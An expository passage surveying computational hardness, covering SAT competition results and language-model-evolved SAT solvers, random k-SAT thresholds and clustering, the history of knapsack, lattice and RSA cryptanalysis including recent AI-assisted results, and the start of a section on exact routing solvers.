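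The rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* specify a set of 300 to 600 formulas, so the sequential winner solved between 46% and 92% of them. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that that year's set had 400 formulas. The sequential winner solved 327, and the parallel winner, running on 32 cores, solved 337, leaving 63 unsolved. The organisers list the answer as unknown for 62 of the 400.

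More hardware helps only a little. In 2026 the cloud track allowed 160,000 seconds of processor time for each formula, 32 times as much as the sequential track, and its winner solved only 25 more formulas. Part of the extra time is lost because the copies of CDCL repeat each other's work. Exponential growth also limits the gain, since a formula that needs a billion times more steps than the limit allows will still be unsolved after a 32-fold increase.

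Many unsolved formulas are small. Formulas that compare two differently built multiplication circuits or encode attacks on modern ciphers become too hard for plain CDCL at quite small sizes. Solvers that handle industrial formulas with millions of variables can also fail on random formulas with a few hundred.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

Most of a solver's speed comes from heuristics that experts have tuned over decades, and the number of possible variations is huge. Language models that write code can try many of them. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from NVIDIA, describes SATLUTION, a system that edits complete solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. It starts from five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model plans a change and another writes the code. The system then compiles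 the new solver, checks that its answers and proofs are correct, and runs it on the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, using 800 processor nodes. The results go back to the planning model. Humans wrote the first rules, such as how to organise the code and which checks to run, and the models added to them. The system did consistently worse without the human rules.

After about 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the best solvers on the 2025 formulas, which the system hadn't used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344, while the winner and runner-up of the 2025 competition solved 334 and 331. All of them ran on the researchers' own machines, where the official winner solved seven more formulas than it had in the competition. The comparison looks fair, although an official entry would have been stronger evidence. The lead of 13 formulas is sizeable, since the official first and second places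 were six apart, but human developers achieve the same kind of improvement from one year to the next. Some of the system's gain came from combining the strengths of the five original solvers.

Sun and colleagues gave the models in their system, AutoModSAT, much less code to work on. They considered Kissat's source code too long and entangled for a language model to modify reliably, so they wrote a simpler solver with seven heuristics in separate functions. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote these functions, using up to 50 requests for each of eleven datasets. The researchers scored the solvers by average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. AutoModSAT improved on the simple solver by about 40% and on Kissat and CaDiCaL, another leading solver, by more than 30% on average. Even after the researchers tuned the settings of Kissat and CaDiCaL for each dataset, AutoModSAT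 had the best score on eight of the eleven. An earlier system by Sun, AutoSAT, had beaten Kissat on only four of 19 datasets.

One of the new heuristics restarts the search when recent learned clauses look much worse than the long-run average. The threshold is 1.2, and its only known justification is its results. Human developers had already used similar rules. As Sun and colleagues expected, the solvers also did poorly on datasets from fields the model hadn't tuned them for. This fits the suspicion that industrial formulas don't share one hidden property, because a heuristic that exploited such a property should work across fields.

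In 2026 the SAT competition set up separate categories for solvers that AI has generated or tuned. Under the official rules, these solvers face the same requirements as the others but can't win the regular prizes. Instead, each track has one award for the best AI-generated solver and one for the best AI-tuned solver. *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that a team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the parallel AI category for formulas with solutions. The article reads like publicity and gives no count of solved formulas. It also states that an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best conventional one to win, but the official description of the tracks doesn't include this condition. SAtRes writes that Mallob solved more formulas than any other system. If that includes the AI categories,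 no AI-written solver beat the best conventional one overall.

An agent that only improves CDCL's heuristics is still subject to the lower bounds on resolution, because its solver still produces resolution proofs. To solve the pigeonhole formulas efficiently, it would have to add a different kind of reasoning, as Satsuma does.

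## Random satisfiability and where the hard instances lie

Researchers use random formulas to study how hard a typical instance is. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables, and a formula with a few hundred variables can be too hard for a solver.

### The ratio of clauses to variables

A random k-SAT formula with n variables has rn clauses, where r is the ratio of clauses to variables. Each clause contains k different variables chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability one half.

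A short calculation gives a ratio above which random 3-SAT formulas almost never have a solution. Fix one assignment of the variables. As with Max-3-SAT, each clause is true under it with probability 7/8. The clauses are independent, so all rn of them are true with probability (7/8)^(rn). There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the average number of solutions per formula is

2ⁿ · (7/8)^(rn)

The share of formulas with a solution can't exceed this average. If r is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, the average shrinks towards zero as n grows, and so does the share. This is the *first-moment bound*.

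In experiments the change comes at a lower ratio of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, report that random 3-SAT formulas almost always have a solution at ratios well below 4 and almost never at ratios well above 5, and that the range between narrows as the number of variables grows. The *threshold* is the ratio at which the share of formulas with a solution drops from nearly one to nearly zero, and the best estimate of it for very large formulas is 4.267.

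The first-moment bound is too high because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.6, formulas average about 2 × 10³⁴ solutions, although nearly all have none. A formula with one solution usually has many, because flipping any variable that no clause depends on gives another. The bound drops to about 4.64 if we count only solutions in which changing any false variable to true would break a clause, which excludes many of these near-copies. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (Friedrich and Rothenberger, 2019) gives 3.52 and 4.49 as the proven lower and upper bounds on the 3-SAT threshold. The lower bounds come from analysing simple algorithms that almost always find a solution.

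The relative gap between the two numbers shrinks as clauses get longer. The 8-SAT figure is experimental and comes from *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025).

| Clause length k | First-moment bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1 (proven) |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 (estimate) |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.931 (estimate) |
| 8 | 177.1 | about 176 (observed) |

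### Where the running time peaks

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991), in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, drew attention to the link between such thresholds and running time. One of their problems was to find a Hamilton circuit, a round trip that visits every dot in a network once. They generated 20 random networks for each size and average number of lines per dot, ran a backtracking search on each, and counted its steps. Sparse networks almost never had a circuit, and the search quickly ruled one out. Dense networks had so many that the search soon found one. The number of steps rose steeply in between, at the point where the chance of a circuit fell to nearly zero. The researchers cut off the longest runs, so their averages understate the peak.

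Cheeseman and colleagues found similar peaks in difficulty for network colouring and satisfiability. Earlier researchers had called network colouring almost always easy, and Cheeseman's group explained that those researchers had used networks far from the boundary. The group argued that the peak occurs because instances near the boundary have many near-solutions that differ greatly from one another. A search that relies on local information can follow one of these almost to the end before it fails.

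Their evidence for satisfiability was weaker, since the peak faded as clauses got longer. A year later Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how to generate random formulas that are reliably hard. They used clauses of a fixed length and a backtracking solver with unit propagation, an ancestor of CDCL. Their curves for 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables show the median number of times the solver calls itself at ratios of clauses to variables from 1 to 8. Below a ratio of about 3, most formulas take almost no work. The median then climbs steeply, peaks near the ratio at which half the formulas have a solution, and falls to a moderate level above 6. Crawford and Auton (1996) plotted the same curves for 200 variables. Later experiments found the pattern for longer clauses too, with a much higher peak, so the fading that Cheeseman and colleagues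 saw probably came from how they generated and simplified their formulas, as they suspected.

The choice of distribution had misled people before. Early studies let the length of each clause vary at random and found that a backtracking solver needed only polynomial time on average. John Franco and Marvin Paull then showed that a fixed number of random guesses would almost always find a solution to these formulas. According to Cook and Mitchell, most published experiments with such formulas had used ratios of clauses to variables in the easy region, where solvers sometimes solved formulas with thousands of variables after two or three wrong choices.

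Near the peak, the average work done by Crawford and Auton's solver grew roughly as 2^(n/19.5), and at higher ratios it grew as about 2^(n/68). Going from 200 to 600 variables therefore multiplies the work by about 1.5 million near the peak and by about 60 at the higher ratios. The growth is exponential in both regions, but even at the peak the base is only about 1.036. The best worst-case bound, the PPSZ guarantee for all 3-SAT formulas, has a base of 1.307, so hard random formulas are much easier than it allows for.

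The left side of the curve is less regular than the right. Gent and Walsh (1996) found regions where formulas are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard, although better backtracking methods can solve some of these exceptions. Moshe Vardi and his colleagues ran three solvers built on different principles and found that the ratio at which the median time turns from polynomial to exponential seems to depend partly on the solver. The threshold above which formulas usually have no solution depends only on the formulas.

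A problem can have a sharp threshold without being hard. Cheeseman and colleagues found no phase boundary for 2-SAT, which is in P, and suggested that having a phase transition might separate hard problems from easy ones. Soon afterwards, Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed, and separately Andreas Goerdt, proved that random 2-SAT has a sharp threshold at exactly one clause per variable. Every 2-SAT formula, including those at the threshold, can be solved in linear time.

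### Long proofs for almost every formula

CDCL provably takes exponential time on nearly all random 3-SAT formulas above the threshold, where almost none have a solution. In 1988 Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that for any fixed ratio above the threshold there is a constant κ > 0 such that almost no random 3-SAT formula has a resolution proof shorter than 2^(κn). A CDCL run can't be shorter than the shortest such proof. This bound covers nearly all formulas from a natural distribution, whereas Haken's covers only the special family of pigeonhole formulas.

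A later argument by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson makes the reason fairly clear. In a large random formula, the clauses in any small set hardly overlap, so many of their variables appear in only one clause and can be set to make that clause true. Any contradiction must therefore draw on at least a fixed fraction of all the clauses. Each clause in a resolution proof has a count, the number of original clauses needed to imply it. The count starts at one and ends above that fraction, and a resolution step can at most add two counts together. So some clause in the proof needs a set of original clauses that is large, but small enough that many variables still appear in it only once. Each of those variables must also appear in the derived clause, whose length is therefore proportional to n. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that if a formula has short clauses and every resolution proof of it contains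 such a long clause, then all those proofs are exponentially long.

This seems to conflict with the experiments, where formulas at high ratios look easy. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, by Beame, Karp and colleagues, reconciled the two. For 3-SAT with n variables and a clause-to-variable ratio of r, a simple procedure almost always produces a proof in about 2^(n/r) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent, and every resolution proof has at least about 2^(n/r^(4+ε)) steps. Difficulty therefore declines gradually as the ratio grows, with no isolated point of hardness at the threshold. Proofs become polynomial only when the number of clauses approaches n², whereas at a fixed ratio it grows only in proportion to n.

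No comparable theorem covers formulas that have solutions, and programs that only look for solutions do much better on them. WalkSAT, from the early 1990s, starts with a random assignment and repeatedly picks a false clause. It then flips one of that clause's variables, sometimes the one that leaves the most clauses true and sometimes one at random. At 2,000 variables and a ratio of 4.24, where half of formulas were then estimated to have solutions, WalkSAT solved about half of the formulas in about an hour each, so it must have solved most of those that had a solution. Backtracking solvers were impractical much beyond 400 variables. But WalkSAT can never show that a formula has no solution.

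### Clusters and survey propagation

Physicists approached random formulas with the mathematics of spin glasses, treating the number of false clauses as an energy. They mainly found that the set of solutions changes shape before it disappears. At low ratios, one can move between almost any two solutions by changing a few variables at a time and passing only through other solutions. Above a *clustering* threshold, the solutions split into exponentially many clusters that lie far apart. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) gives this threshold as 3.86 for 3-SAT and 9.38 for 4-SAT. Some clusters also contain *frozen* variables, which have the same value in every solution of the cluster. An algorithm that sets a frozen variable to the wrong value rules out every solution in that cluster.

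In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina turned this picture into an algorithm called *survey propagation*. For each variable in each clause, it estimates the fraction of clusters in which the clause's other variables all have values that fail to satisfy it, so that this variable must. If a clause contains x, y and z, and other clauses force y to the wrong value in half of the clusters and z in 40%, the estimate for x is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. The algorithm recalculates all the estimates until they settle, fixes the variable most strongly biased toward one value, simplifies the formula and starts again.

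The multiplication treats y and z as independent. This is nearly right in large formulas, where chains of clauses linking y to z outside the original clause are typically long. In small formulas, short chains make the estimates less accurate, so survey propagation works better on large random formulas than on small ones.

The physicists' calculations also produced the 4.267 estimate for 3-SAT, but they were not proofs. In 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved that for large enough k the threshold exists and lies exactly where the physicists had predicted, about half a clause per variable below the first-moment bound. Their proof does not specify how large k must be, and for smaller k, from 3 up, the existence of a fixed threshold is still a conjecture.

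### The overlap gap property

Clustering alone doesn't explain why algorithms stall. Focused Metropolis search, a relative of WalkSAT, finds solutions of large 4-SAT formulas at a ratio of about 9.8, well past the clustering threshold. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan began developing a sharper explanation in 2014 with work on local algorithms for random networks. It relies on a stronger condition, the *overlap gap property*, which means that two solutions can be very similar or very different but never moderately similar.

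Suppose that any two solutions agree on either more than 90% of the variables or fewer than 60%, even when they solve different formulas, one made from the other by replacing some clauses. Suppose also that an algorithm's answer changes on fewer than 10% of the variables when one clause changes. We run the algorithm on a random formula, then replace the clauses one at a time with new random ones, rerunning it after each replacement. Once every clause is new, the formula is unrelated to the first, so the first and last answers agree on only about half the variables. Agreement with the first answer therefore falls from 100% to about 50% in steps of less than 10 points, and at some step it must be between 60% and 90%. Two solutions can't agree to that extent, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one formula.

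The argument uses only the stability of the algorithms, so it rules out whole families of them, including methods that look at a fixed neighbourhood of each variable and methods whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the input. For large k, the best algorithm with a proof of success is Amin Coja-Oghlan's, which works up to a ratio of about 2ᵏ ln k / k, or only about 7% of the threshold at k = 100. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang proved that low-degree polynomials fail above roughly five times Coja-Oghlan's ratio, so there is a very wide range of ratios where solutions exist but no known efficient method finds them.

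However, the overlap gap property doesn't prove that every efficient algorithm fails. Random systems of parity equations also have this property, along with widely separated clusters of solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them in polynomial time. The argument from the overlap gap applies to stable algorithms, and elimination is unstable, since changing one equation can change its answer for a large share of the variables. Nobody knows a similar method for random k-SAT.

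### How industrial formulas differ

In a random 3-SAT formula at the threshold, each variable appears about 13 times on average, and practically none appears 50 times, even among a million variables. *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and Levy, 2017) describes most industrial formulas as *scale-free*, meaning that a few variables appear extremely often and most appear rarely. In the paper's model, the chance of picking variable i for a clause is proportional to i^(−β). With β = 0.5 and the same ratio of clauses to variables, the most common of a million variables appears about 6,400 times.

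If β is above 2/3 in their model of 3-SAT, their proof suggests that most formulas without a solution contain a small contradictory core of clauses about the most common variables. Such a formula can have a short proof, whereas the proof for a uniform random formula must use a fixed fraction of all the clauses. Scale-free structure is only part of the explanation. Friedrich and Rothenberger cite experiments in which solvers handled scale-free random formulas faster than uniform ones, but median times near the threshold still seemed to grow exponentially. Mull and colleagues showed that random formulas with added community structure can also need exponentially long proofs.

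Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest another difference: industrial formulas are compressible. A program that translates a circuit or a timetable into clauses repeats the same patterns many times, so a short description generates the whole formula, while a random formula has no such description. But compressibility can't be enough to make a formula easy either, because the pigeonhole formulas have very short descriptions and are hard for resolution.

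Ansótegui and colleagues call it well known that solvers that do well on industrial formulas do badly on random ones, and the reverse. This is unsurprising, because CDCL benefits from short chains of implications and small contradictions, which random formulas near the threshold lack, while local search struggles with circuits, where changing one input means changing a long chain of wires and each flip along the way breaks a clause. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) gives evidence in one direction. It tested Kissat, which won all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT competition, and YalSAT, a local search program that won the 2017 track for random formulas. Critically hard random formulas were already challenging for both at sizes far below the millions of variables common in applications. A new local search program, DOCSAT, solved a larger share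 of them, so specialised methods for random formulas are still improving.

### Neural networks near the threshold

Many papers report that neural networks can solve satisfiability problems, but often after testing them on only a few formulas that the researchers chose themselves. Skenderi and colleagues built a common benchmark from random formulas on both sides of the threshold. They trained two networks, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, on formulas with up to 256 variables. Both are *graph neural networks*, which repeatedly pass messages between variables and clauses. Survey propagation does this too, but physicists derived its update rules, whereas the networks learn theirs from examples.

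The researchers compared the networks with simulated annealing and focused Metropolis search. Simulated annealing makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that increase the number of false clauses. Focused Metropolis search picks a false clause at random and then one of its variables. It flips the variable if the number of false clauses doesn't rise, and otherwise flips it with a probability that shrinks with each extra false clause. The last two columns give the estimated highest ratio at which each method still finds solutions as formulas become very large.

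| Method | 3-SAT solved, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT solved, up to 256 variables | Highest ratio, 3-SAT | Highest ratio, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84% | 48% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92% | 67% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 99% | 83% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | over 99.9% | 95% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

Survey propagation reached 4.2 and 9.7. The percentages somewhat overstate how well focused Metropolis search did, because a formula counted as solvable only if one of the methods had solved it, and long runs of focused Metropolis search found most of those solutions. The estimates for large formulas don't have this problem and give the same ranking.

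The networks were also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables at a ratio of 4.1, focused Metropolis search took 1.8 seconds on average, NeuroSAT 14.6 and QuerySAT 134, not counting training. QuerySAT looks nearly competitive on 3-SAT alone, which most earlier comparisons had used, but it falls behind on 4-SAT, and further behind on formulas larger than those in the training set.

The overlap gap property sets a theoretical limit on how well networks can solve random formulas if they pass messages a fixed number of times. Skenderi and colleagues let the number of message-passing rounds grow with the number of variables, so that limit doesn't apply to their tests. The networks may do worse on large formulas because they were trained only on small ones, and a network that learned rules independent of size might do better. NeuroSAT and QuerySAT are established designs, not the newest,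 so the benchmark doesn't show what a larger or better-trained network could do.

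## Cryptography, where hardness has held

Cryptographers deliberately look for hard problems, so that anyone who intercepts a message would have to solve one to read it. In *public-key* cryptography, a user publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a matching private key to decrypt it. In RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. Current practice is to use keys of at least 2048 bits, and nobody has publicly factored an RSA number of that size.

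### Hard instances on demand

A cipher needs nearly every key to be hard to break, and NP-hardness does not guarantee this. Unless P equals NP, every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may be rare. If only one key in a thousand were hard to break, the other 999 users would have no protection. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that even a proof that no efficient method factors every number would not assure an RSA user that their own key is hard to factor. Ajtai (1998), in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems*, makes the same point about the problems that theorists usually assume to be hard. Those problems are assumed to be hard in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. Russell Impagliazzo based his five possible worlds on this gap.

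The intended receiver also needs a secret shortcut, called a *trapdoor*, which makes it unlikely that breaking a cipher could be NP-hard. Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* cites a theorem of Gilles Brassard. Roughly, if breaking a cryptosystem were NP-hard, the "no" answers to every problem in NP would have short evidence, as the "yes" answers do, and almost no specialist believes that. This follows because an encrypted message normally has only one correct decryption, so showing that decryption proves the answer, yes or no, to any question about the message, such as whether it begins with the letter A.

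### The knapsack scheme

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed a cipher based on the subset-sum problem, also known as the knapsack problem. Given a list of numbers, called weights, and a target, the task is to find which weights add up to the target. The general problem is NP-complete, but some lists are easy to solve. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each weight is larger than all the earlier ones together. Reaching 23 requires 14, because the other weights only add up to 12. That leaves 9, which requires 7 and then 2.

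The receiver starts with an easy list like this one and disguises it. Suppose she secretly picks the multiplier 17 and the modulus 31. She multiplies each weight by 17, divides by 31 and keeps the remainder, then publishes the resulting list, 3, 20, 26, 21. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, someone adds the first, third and fourth public weights and sends the total, 50. An eavesdropper has to find out which of the public weights add up to 50. The receiver multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 11 × 17 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. The result, 550, leaves a remainder of 23, and she uses the easy list to turn 23 back into 1, 0, 1, 1.

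A realistic key had about 100 weights of up to 200 bits each, in shuffled order. The best general method for subset-sum needs about 2⁵⁰ (10¹⁵) steps for 100 weights, which seemed safe enough at the time. The scheme could also run more than 100 times faster than RSA.

However, the disguise leaves a trace. Multiplying the four public weights by 11/31 gives 1.06, 7.10, 9.23 and 7.45. Each result exceeds a whole number by exactly the corresponding secret weight divided by 31, so the smallest secret weights give results very close to whole numbers. In a full-sized key, the closest are within about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the weights were random, there would almost never be a useful fraction that did this to several of them at once. In 1982 Adi Shamir showed how to find such a fraction in polynomial time. He used H. W. Lenstra's theorem that whole numbers satisfying a set of linear inequalities can be found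 quickly if the number of unknowns is fixed. The attacker doesn't know which public weights hide the smallest secret ones, but can try every choice of five. The number of choices grows only as the fifth power of the list's length.

The attacker doesn't need the receiver's own numbers either. Any fraction close enough to 11/31 will do, and 17/48 is one:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Message 50 becomes |
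|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | 3 | 20 | 26 | 21 | 50 |
| Receiver's list (× 11, modulo 31) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 23 = 2 + 7 + 14 |
| Attacker's list (× 17, modulo 48) | 3 | 4 | 10 | 21 | 34 = 3 + 10 + 21 |

The attacker's list is also easy and yields the same bits. Lagarias proved that a variant of the attack breaks all but a small share of keys, and that this share shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer.

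*Scientific American* reported in 1982 that Shamir had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem. Lenstra, in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, pointed out that Shamir had solved only the instances that Merkle and Hellman's recipe produces. The general problem is NP-complete. Ernest Brickell soon broke a version that repeated the disguise several times. Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found methods that solve many knapsacks with no hidden structure, provided the weights are large enough compared with their number. So the scheme's disguise was reversible, and many ordinary instances of the underlying problem were easy anyway.

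### Ajtai's reduction

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found problems for which a typical instance is provably as hard as the worst instance of another problem. They concern *lattices*, the regular grids of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given vectors. The given vectors may be long even if the lattice contains short ones. For example, (8, 3) and (5, 2) generate a lattice that contains (1, 0), which is twice the first minus three times the second. Finding the shortest vector is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a practical way to find even a reasonably short one in several hundred dimensions.

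Regev, in *Lattice-based Cryptography*, outlines the proof for a function that is again a subset sum. It has a long list of weights, each a row of n numbers, and the sums wrap around at a fixed modulus. Unlike Merkle and Hellman's weights, these are completely random. An attacker has to find a *collision*, two different selections of weights with the same sum. Suppose a program can do this for random lists, even if it only succeeds occasionally. One can then use it to find a short vector in any lattice at all:

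1. Pick many random points near the origin.
2. For each point, keep only its position within the cell of the lattice that contains it. If the points are spread widely enough, these positions are almost perfectly uniform, whatever the lattice was, so they serve as a random list of weights.
3. Give this list to the program. The collision it finds is a way of adding some positions and subtracting others so that they cancel almost exactly.
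4. Add and subtract the original points in the same way. The result is fairly short, because every point was near the origin, and it lies almost exactly on a lattice point. Rounding it gives a short lattice vector.

The vector could be zero, which would make it useless. But a position within a cell doesn't determine which point it came from, so even a program designed to be unhelpful couldn't reliably make the vector zero.

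The reduction answers Cai and Cusick's objection about RSA, because if any lattices at all are hard in the relevant sense, randomly chosen keys are hard too. Random lists can also contain a trapdoor. Ajtai recalls in *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem* that one can generate a random lattice together with a short vector in it that others can't find. In subset-sum terms, the designer draws every weight but the last at random, then picks the last so that a secret selection of the weights adds up to zero. If the list is long enough, the last weight looks random too.

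The theorem doesn't prove that the lattice problems are hard. Regev also explains that the approximate versions used in cryptography are not believed to be NP-hard, which fits Brassard's theorem. The early schemes were impractical. Regev estimates that one of them, by Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork, would need a public key of several gigabytes. Later designers shrank the keys by using *structured* lattices, in which a few numbers determine many of the vectors. Two standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on such lattices. Both are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. The worst-case guarantee is weaker for structured lattices because it covers only lattices with the same structure. Designers choose key sizes based on how much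 computation the best known attacks need.

### How far attacks have come

Odlyzko recalls that people long considered RSA numbers of about 500 bits quite secure. A 512-bit number fell in 1999, and the records have continued to rise:

| Year | Bits | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 426 | about 600 contributors over eight months |
| 1999 | 512 | about eight months |
| 2020 | 829 | 2,700 processor-core-years |
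| 2026 | 862 | 4,900 GPU-days, about $414,000 |
| 2026 | 896 | about 30 GPU-years, in ten days |

The 2020 figure comes from *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit number in September 2026 by moving existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). AI coding agents helped write and tune the code. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, took a similar approach with Claude to factor the 896-bit number later that month. Both used an existing algorithm, the number field sieve, whose running time grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial.

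In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring the 862-bit number. At Lu's prices, that would cost about four quadrillion dollars, more than thirty times the world's annual economic output. But Weis thinks the old 1024-bit keys are coming within reach of organisations with large data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA systems.

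SAT solvers can also be used to attack ciphers and hash functions. A cipher is a circuit, so an attacker can write a formula whose solution is the key. For a *hash function*, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, the solution is a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. Standard designs repeat a simple scrambling step many times, and solvers succeed only when most of the repetitions are removed. In 2006 Ilya Mironov and Lintao Zhang used a SAT solver to find collisions in the full version of MD5, an old hash function, but the solver only completed an attack that Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had already largely worked out. SHA-256, the most widely used hash function today, has 64 steps. In 2024 Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and their colleagues used SAT-based tools to produce a collision for 31 steps, and for 39 steps when they could also choose the starting value, which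 the real function fixes.

These formulas are highly regular, like the industrial ones that solvers handle well. But the designers arranged the regularity so that every output bit depends on every input bit in a complicated way. Setting a few variables therefore forces hardly any others, so CDCL can deduce little from each choice.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. One improved an attack on AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, with some of its rounds removed. The other weakened HAWK, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as the only lattice-based scheme among the nine signature candidates then in the third round of a NIST competition. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions,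 and Claude found one. HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). Neither result affects a system in use. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Claude developed the AES attack in about a week and that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

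In late November rumours spread that an AI company had learned to factor large numbers quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them partly to a blog comment by Scott Aaronson, which he later struck out. The research that Anthropic published on 30 November did not concern RSA. Its main result is a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, with a running time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers found that, at the key sizes in the standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* gives their preliminary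 estimate that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest variants.

The algorithm exploits the algebraic structure that makes the standards efficient, and CIRG expects improvements soon. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic said the findings had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Merkle and Hellman's scheme and HAWK also failed because of structure their designers built in, so it is reasonable to trust unstructured lattices more. But the evidence that any of these schemes is secure is mostly that attacks on it have failed, and cryptographers discard the schemes that attacks break.

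### What the hard problem guards

In 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego and Inria Nancy described a way to forge RSA signatures for a 1024-bit key without factoring it. According to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026), their computation took about 1,380 core-years, while factoring such a key would take 500,000 to a million core-years. The attack needs a kind of access to the key's owner that most systems don't allow, and the work had not yet passed peer review.

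Key generation matters as well. In 2012 two research teams found tens of thousands of RSA keys on the internet that were easy to factor, because the devices that made them had chosen their primes with too little randomness. Properly generated keys were still as hard to factor as before.

Most attackers avoid the mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that Edward Snowden's leaks attributed to the US National Security Agency, including tampering with hardware in the post, tapping the private cables between data centres, and obtaining keys by legal order or break-in. The essay concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. Keith Adams's proposal to confine AI with hard problems, made in the venture firm Pebblebed's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, would also be open to attacks that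 bypass those problems. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports a typical case from September 2026, in which a criminal group claimed to have taken two terabytes of FBI employee data through a flaw in the software behind a jobs website.

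## Exact solvers for routing and scheduling

Delivery firms and factories have to solve whatever instances their business produces, whereas cryptographers look for hard ones. Two standard problems for these businesses are NP-hard. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. In job-shop scheduling, each job is a series of tasks that must be done in a fixed order on particular machines. Each machine can do one task at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

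William Cook, in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, disputes the popular view that nobody can solve realistic examples exactly. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that a desktop computer found the shortest tour of 383 mountains, with proof, in 0.88 seconds. Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 cities. That estimate is roughly right for a program that checks all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours one by one, at about a billion a second.

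### A tour of six towns

Suppose six towns form two triangles. The sides of the triangles are roads of length 2, and three bridges of length 1 each join a town in one triangle to a town in the other. There are no other roads. One tour follows two sides of the first triangle, crosses a bridge, follows two sides of the second and returns by another bridge, for a total length of 10. To prove that no tour is shorter, a solver first makes the problem easier.

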